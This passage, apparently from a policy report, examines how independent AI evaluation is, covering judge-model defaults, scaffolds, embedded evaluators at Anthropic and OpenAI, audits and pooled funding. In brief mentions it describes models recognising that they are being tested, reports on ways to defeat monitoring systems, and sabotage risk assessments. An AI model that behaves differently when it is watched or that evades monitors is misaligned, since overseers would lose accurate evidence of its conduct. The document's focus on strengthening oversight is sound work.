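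But Promptfoo had this default before the purchase. A copy that DagsHub, a code-hosting site, stored in May 2024 includes instructions to supply an OpenAI key for tests with a judge model or choose another judge. DeepEval, another evaluation toolkit, also uses OpenAI's models as judges by default. Outsiders can use the old copy of Promptfoo to check whether the new owner changed the default, which would have been difficult with a closed product.

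The default model matters more when Promptfoo attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Promptfoo's *Grading results* page shows that a single setting chooses the model that both writes the attacks and grades the responses. If that model doesn't generate a certain kind of attack, it may also fail to recognise the damage when such an attack succeeds. Users can switch to a different model, including one that runs on their own computer.

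OpenAI can also force teams to change judges by retiring a model. It plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as its replacement, so teams that use GPT-5 as their judge will need another one. If the new judge is stricter, a rival's model tested in January will look worse than an equally good OpenAI model tested in November, unless the team kept the November answers and grades them again with the new judge.

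None of this shows that Promptfoo favours OpenAI. But a bias would be harder to discover here than on a public leaderboard, because companies mostly keep their results to themselves. If the default judge gave OpenAI's models two extra points, thousands of buyers might each see a small, believable lead, and nobody would have all the results. A single buyer can check for bias by grading the same answers with two or three judges from different companies, which requires changing only one option.

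### Codex as a common scaffold

OpenAI suggests its open-source coding agent, Codex, as a shared scaffold for models from different companies. It also asks outside testers to run at least a baseline test of its own models in Codex, because customers are likely to use them that way. The request makes sense, given how badly GPT-5.4 did on CORE-Bench in the benchmark creators' scaffold. But the baseline can favor OpenAI in a comparison if testers run its models in Codex and everyone else's in a basic scaffold. Other developers' models need an equally good scaffold, such as Claude Code for Anthropic's.

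Using Codex to test every company's models is riskier. OpenAI has warned that a standard scaffold can understate a model's ability, and that applies equally to a rival's model running in Codex, which OpenAI develops alongside its own models.

The connection to the model is one likely source of trouble. Vaughan (2026) explains in *The August 2026 Deprecation Wave* that since February 2026 Codex has communicated with models only through OpenAI's Responses API, and that OpenAI removed support for an older format, Chat Completions, which many other companies' services accept. The change reportedly raised scores on SWE-bench. A rival's model now needs a service that accepts the new format, or a program that translates between the two. MiniMax found that such details can matter a great deal.

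In METR's tests and those on CORE-Bench and CocoaBench, OpenAI's models did much better in Codex than in some scaffolds and no better than in others. But these comparisons ran Codex with OpenAI's models and Claude Code with Anthropic's, so they can't show whether Codex puts rivals' models at a disadvantage.

To find out, a tester has to run both companies' models in both kinds of scaffold. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

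| | Scaffold from Alder's developer | Scaffold from an outside group |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 80% | 72% |
| Birch | 70% | 74% |
| **Alder's lead** | **10 points** | **−2 points** |

Alder's lead over Birch is 12 points larger in the scaffold from Alder's developer than in the outside scaffold. The outside scaffold might suit Birch, so a careful tester would add several more, including one from Birch's developer. Even if the 12-point difference held up, it wouldn't prove that Alder's developer had designed its scaffold to hurt Birch. The developer may simply have trained Alder to work in that scaffold, which benefits customers who buy both the model and the scaffold. But the tester shouldn't describe the developer's scaffold as neutral.

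A tester who chooses Codex as the fixed scaffold also has to use the same version for every model. If OpenAI improved Codex between the test of Birch in January and the test of Alder in March, Alder's score would also reflect two months of work on the scaffold.

### The case for developers' tools

Developers often pay for tests that wouldn't otherwise exist. FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million, according to a rough estimate in the forum discussion. Epoch AI approached several potential funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI, which provided money and technical expertise. Without a sponsor, the benchmark might have been smaller or never appeared.

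Developers can also test their own models before anyone else can. Promptfoo had 23 employees when OpenAI bought it, and its founders expected to gain resources and access to research on how models work and run. A tool that starts with a developer doesn't have to stay with it, as Petri showed when it passed from Anthropic to Meridian Labs.

Some of the largest measured distortions have come from tools that no model developer owned, such as the CORE-Bench creators' scaffold and ARC Prize's standard one. OpenAI found the problem with ARC Prize's scaffold because its own model had scored unexpectedly low. A developer has a strong reason to look for errors that hurt its own models, so errors that hurt its competitors are more likely to remain if it is the only one that can inspect the test.

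Open code gives users some protection against a toolkit's owner. If OpenAI dropped support for Claude models, anyone could copy the last version of Promptfoo that worked with them and keep developing it. But someone would have to update the copy's connections each time a model provider changed its interface. Most users would probably stay with the original as long as it worked well enough, so a gradual decline in support for rivals would be less likely to drive them away than a sudden break. The licence also doesn't oblige OpenAI to publish what it builds into Frontier, where business customers will run many of their tests.

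## Ways to keep evaluation tools independent

If rivals distrust the bookkeeping benchmark because Alder's developer runs it, the developer can give some control to someone else. How much this helps depends on who pays for the test, who can change the software, who chooses the tasks, who may publish the results and who can keep a working copy if they leave. Each arrangement in this section changes only some of these, and the last two arrangements are still proposals.

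| Arrangement | What the developer gives up | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A non-profit takes over the tool | Power to change the software and its defaults | Influence through money, staff and the original design |
| A government institute runs the tool or the test | Power to change the software and choose the tasks | Control over access to unreleased models; the government also has aims of its own |
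| A consortium sets the test | Power to decide alone | Power to decide together with other members |
| Outside evaluators work inside the company | Sole knowledge of internal evidence | Control over much of what evaluators see and print |
| Professional auditors check the company | Power to set the scope and terms | Choice and payment of the auditor, unless rules prevent it |
| A common fund pays the testers | Choice and payment of the tester | Control over access, and the industry's influence on the fund |

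### Petri's move to Meridian Labs

In May 2026, Anthropic handed the development of Petri, its tool for auditing models' behavior, to the non-profit Meridian Labs. Anthropic says the move will help keep Petri independent of any AI lab, so that people across the industry see its results as neutral. It compares the transfer with its donation of the Model Context Protocol to the Linux Foundation.

Petri was open source before the transfer and still is, so anyone can make their own version. The transfer changed who maintains the official one. Meridian now decides which scenarios come with Petri, how the judge model scores them and which bugs to fix first. These decisions matter because many users never change the defaults. Until May, even the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's models partly with a tool that Anthropic maintained.

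The transfer left Anthropic's earlier choices in place. Petri and its default standard of good conduct both came out of an Anthropic research programme. Anthropic also built Bloom, which now generates scenarios for Petri. Because the company uses Petri heavily, it is still likely to report faults in Petri that disadvantage Claude sooner than faults that disadvantage a rival.

In its announcement, Anthropic doesn't name Meridian's founders, funders or board members, or say whether it will pay for further work on Petri. If one developer supplied most of Meridian's income, that developer could influence Petri without any formal rights over it. As with Promptfoo, outsiders can look for such influence by comparing versions of the tool from before and after the transfer.

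### Governments with interests of their own

The UK institute built Inspect with public money. No company whose models it tests can sell the toolkit or withdraw it, and anyone can keep a copy. But the institute is no longer the only organisation involved. Anthropic's announcement lists Inspect among Meridian's tools, along with Petri and a program called Scout. The tools work well together, but trouble at Meridian could affect all three.

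An institute that owns its toolkit still needs developers' cooperation to get access to unreleased models, unless a law compels them to give it. A harsh report might make the next developer less willing to cooperate.

A government can also have a stake in the result. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, compares Chinese models with American ones. It doesn't have a developer's commercial motive because it doesn't sell models, but it belongs to a government that wants American companies to lead, and evidence that Chinese models are weaker or less safe supports that goal. Chinese developers could reasonably ask for more than the agency's assurance that its results are fair, just as Anthropic could if OpenAI tested Claude.

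An evaluator can bias a comparison without reporting a false number. Suppose Alder is a domestic model and Birch a foreign one, and each gives harmful answers to 20% of forbidden requests when it runs without a filter. An agency tests Alder through its developer's service, where a filter blocks 90% of harmful answers, and tests a downloaded copy of Birch without a filter. It measures a rate of 2% for Alder and 20% for Birch. The tenfold difference is real for customers who use the models in these two ways, but it doesn't show which model is safer. A fair evaluation would test both models with and without a filter.

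Detailed records would help outsiders discover such differences. The charity Founders Pledge reports that CAISI has adopted the EvalEval Coalition's format for results. But a tester can leave fields blank, so adopting the format doesn't guarantee that a Chinese developer could repeat the comparison. An agency could fill in every field, publish the outputs, and invite an institute from a country with no leading developer to rerun a sample of the tests.

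### Consortia of competitors

In a consortium such as MLCommons, whose members include developers, a company that wants an easier test has to persuade its competitors, who have good reason to reject any rule that favours that company alone. For example, Alder's developer would struggle to add a bookkeeping task that only Alder can solve if Birch's developer also had a vote.

Rivalry between developers does less to keep a test independent when they all want the same thing. None of them gains from a test that every model fails, or from publishing poor results under its own name. If five of a consortium's nine voting members make models, those five can outvote everyone else, even though no single company controls the test. MLCommons withheld the names of the systems in its draft jailbreak test. This may have been sensible for unfinished work, but competing developers would also easily agree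 to a decision like that.

A consortium's rules on access matter as much as its voting rules. If employees of some member companies could read AILuminate's hidden prompts, those companies would have the advantage that OpenAI had with FrontierMath. Richer members can also send more engineers to shape proposals in the working groups long before a vote.

The EvalEval Coalition has much less power over rankings because it maintains a format for recording results and doesn't decide which tests people run. According to Founders Pledge, it has 400 members, and its hosts are Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI. These hosts have interests too, since EleutherAI maintains a toolkit and Hugging Face is a platform for sharing models. But a biased maintainer would have trouble changing a score unnoticed, because the format keeps old records and adds corrections separately.

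Founders Pledge gave the coalition $63,000 for its Evaluation Cards website, less than a sixth of the lowest estimate of FrontierMath's cost. When budgets are this small, a developer could gain influence with a fairly small contribution, perhaps by lending two engineers for a year. The coalition would be wise to disclose such help along with its grants.

### Evaluators inside the company

Non-profits, governments and consortia can all test a finished model, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage is too late. A model can cause harm while its developer is using it internally, months before release, and much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. The final test is even less informative if the model recognises that it is being tested. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to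 work inside developers with the same access as employees.

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised such access in September 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work. It also lists conditions for independence, including that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic can't veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

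OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The fullest account of the terms is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project. METR had finished an assessment at Anthropic shortly before, so its terms can be compared with those of the two OpenAI pilots:

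| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Size** | About 2.5 full-time staff over eleven weeks | Six weeks | Six people for four months |
| **Access** | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews | OpenAI approves the staff and any request for more access | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with employees who lack prior approval |
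| **Redaction** | Anthropic may remove any non-public information | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| **Other limits on publication** | Anthropic has no veto | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Nothing from talks with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

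All three evaluators are allowed to tell readers if the restrictions affected their conclusions, so readers can be more cautious about conclusions with missing evidence. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI declined.

Transluce may not publish results about internal models, which removes much of the public benefit of working inside OpenAI, since outsiders can't test those models. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, but not to buyers or rivals.

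OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. In September, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company wanted time to fix problems before a report appeared. A delay makes sense if the report describes a way to defeat a monitoring system that is still in use, but it does more damage if the report concerns a model that goes on sale in the meantime. In an earlier pilot, METR gave companies less opportunity to delay publication. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participants received a draft one week before publication as notice, not for approval.

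METR's assessment at Anthropic is the best available example of what readers gain from these arrangements, because it told them things they couldn't have learned from Anthropic's public report. In that report, published in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR compared this with the private version. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

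METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December. She declined to give the committee the full report and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify.

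An outside evaluator with access to internal data may still have to rely on the developer's own measure. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which showed Anthropic's models improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

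### How independent the evaluators are

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI, although the companies supply tokens or computing power. METR can refuse payment because it has other funding. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a philanthropic initiative, and in August 2026 METR reported about $71 million more in commitments over six months.

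Social ties, as well as money, could bias an evaluator. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not. He quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

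METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold, which suggests that these ties don't prevent criticism. The ties may still affect milder judgements, such as how strongly to word a finding or how much to demand before starting work. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies influenced the design of its earlier pilot, for instance by leading it to offer participants a "silent exit". If companies can withdraw without readers knowing, the published results may come mainly from those that expected to do well.

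In OpenAI's case, critics worry more about access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for this work exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the voluntary pilots but concludes that they fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

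The word "assessor" also covers different kinds of work. Goodfire will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is evidence of Goodfire's independence, but an assessor that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

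### Turning access into evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes between having access and having evidence, a difference that is easy to miss in the argument over employee-level access. An evaluator can read thousands of internal documents and still be unable to support a conclusion. Even a well-supported conclusion is of little use to outsiders who can't see the support. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, similarly says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

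An evaluator with the right to draw transcripts at random can reach a stronger conclusion than one given a larger set chosen by the developer. Suppose Alder breaks a rule in 1% of its internal runs. A random sample of 300 transcripts would have only about a 5% chance of containing no violation (0.99³⁰⁰), so a clean sample would be good evidence that the true rate is below 1%. If Alder's developer picks the 300 transcripts, a clean sample is consistent with almost any rate.

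OpenAI's agreement with METR gives METR some independence. METR can sample transcripts and saved versions of a model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Its findings will cover only that run, so a problem in another could go unnoticed. Apollo's pilot may be similarly limited. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers warned the restrictions could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. If so, a report of "no evidence of misconduct" would be accurate but would reassure readers more than it should.

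Evaluators can make redacted work somewhat easier to judge by reviewing the redactions. In March, METR (2026) examined the five passages that Anthropic had removed from a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It asked whether the removals struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic said four of the removals protected intellectual property, and METR found that label appropriate. This kind of review works well for five passages, but when most of the key evidence is missing, as in November, readers have to trust the evaluator about nearly everything.

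A similar record of changes helps when a company revises its claims in response to criticism. In May, METR (2026) published both its original and updated reviews of an Anthropic risk report, and explained the differences, because it expected Anthropic to change the report. Readers could see the earlier objections as well as the final agreement.

### Audits with common rules

Each embedded evaluator has so far negotiated its own terms. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose replacing these private agreements with a profession that works under common rules, as financial auditors do. Auditors would use confidential information to check a company's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with the relevant standards. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had founded an institute called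 AVERI to promote the idea.

The proposal gives auditors more control over the choice of tests by letting them define their own measures instead of just confirming the company's. In an audit of Alder, for example, they could ignore its average score on refund tasks and count how often it pays the wrong customer. They would also look at the company as a whole, including how it uses models internally and who decides that a model is safe.

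Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. The second, their near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more confidential information and a broader view of the company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not feasible yet. Findings would also carry conditions and lapse when those conditions no longer hold, because a new model or scaffold can make an audit out of date within days.

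Constant rechecking would be expensive and would strain a small developer's budget more than Google's. The proposal partly addresses this by applying the second level only to companies closest to the state of the art.

Confidentiality is a harder problem because some information is so sensitive that only part of an audit team would see it, on the company's premises. The public might get a redacted report, while the board and sometimes a regulator would get the full one. Developers also have reason to worry about leaks from auditors. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of an access key for public models, although it believes no sensitive information was exposed.

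The greatest danger is capture, in which auditors come to serve the companies they check. If Alder's developer chooses and pays its auditor, it can replace a strict one with a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", based on the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The group includes people from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Epoch AI, organisations that might gain work from such a system. That is a reason to have someone else write the accreditation rules, though not to reject the plan.

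### Paying testers from a common fund

A more direct way to stop developers from shopping for a lenient tester is to have a third party pay the testers. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that leading developers pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud.

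Each developer would pay perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a shared fund. By Koivula and Tlaie's figures, a company that spends $19 billion would pay $9.5 million, and one that spends $100 billion would pay $50 million. They compare these amounts with the average audit fees of large American companies. A non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, which should ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling their money. Assessors would have to move on from a company after a set period.

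The cost looks manageable for the companies. METR's $71 million in new commitments exceeds the largest of these example contributions, so a famous evaluator can apparently raise enough money without the fund. The stronger argument for pooling is that lesser-known assessors can't do the same, and that donations may stop.

A fund would still leave developers with control over access. OpenAI has the right to approve Transluce's staff even though it isn't paying them, and it could demand the same right over an assessor the fund chose. Assessors would also depend on the industry as a whole for money, so they could safely criticise one contributor but might hesitate to conclude that all of them were moving too fast. A legal duty to contribute would make it harder for companies to withdraw their money in response.

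An older and smaller fund illustrates the risk of capture. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, set up the AI Safety Fund to pay for research on evaluation. The forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* said that the Meridian Institute, which is unrelated to Meridian Labs, would run the fund with support from an advisory committee of outside experts. After the institute decided to close, the fund announced that the forum itself would take over management, and described the forum's close connection to leading developers as an advantage. That connection may help a fund that gives research grants, but in a fund that picks inspectors for those developers, it would bring back much of the influence that pooling the money is supposed to remove.
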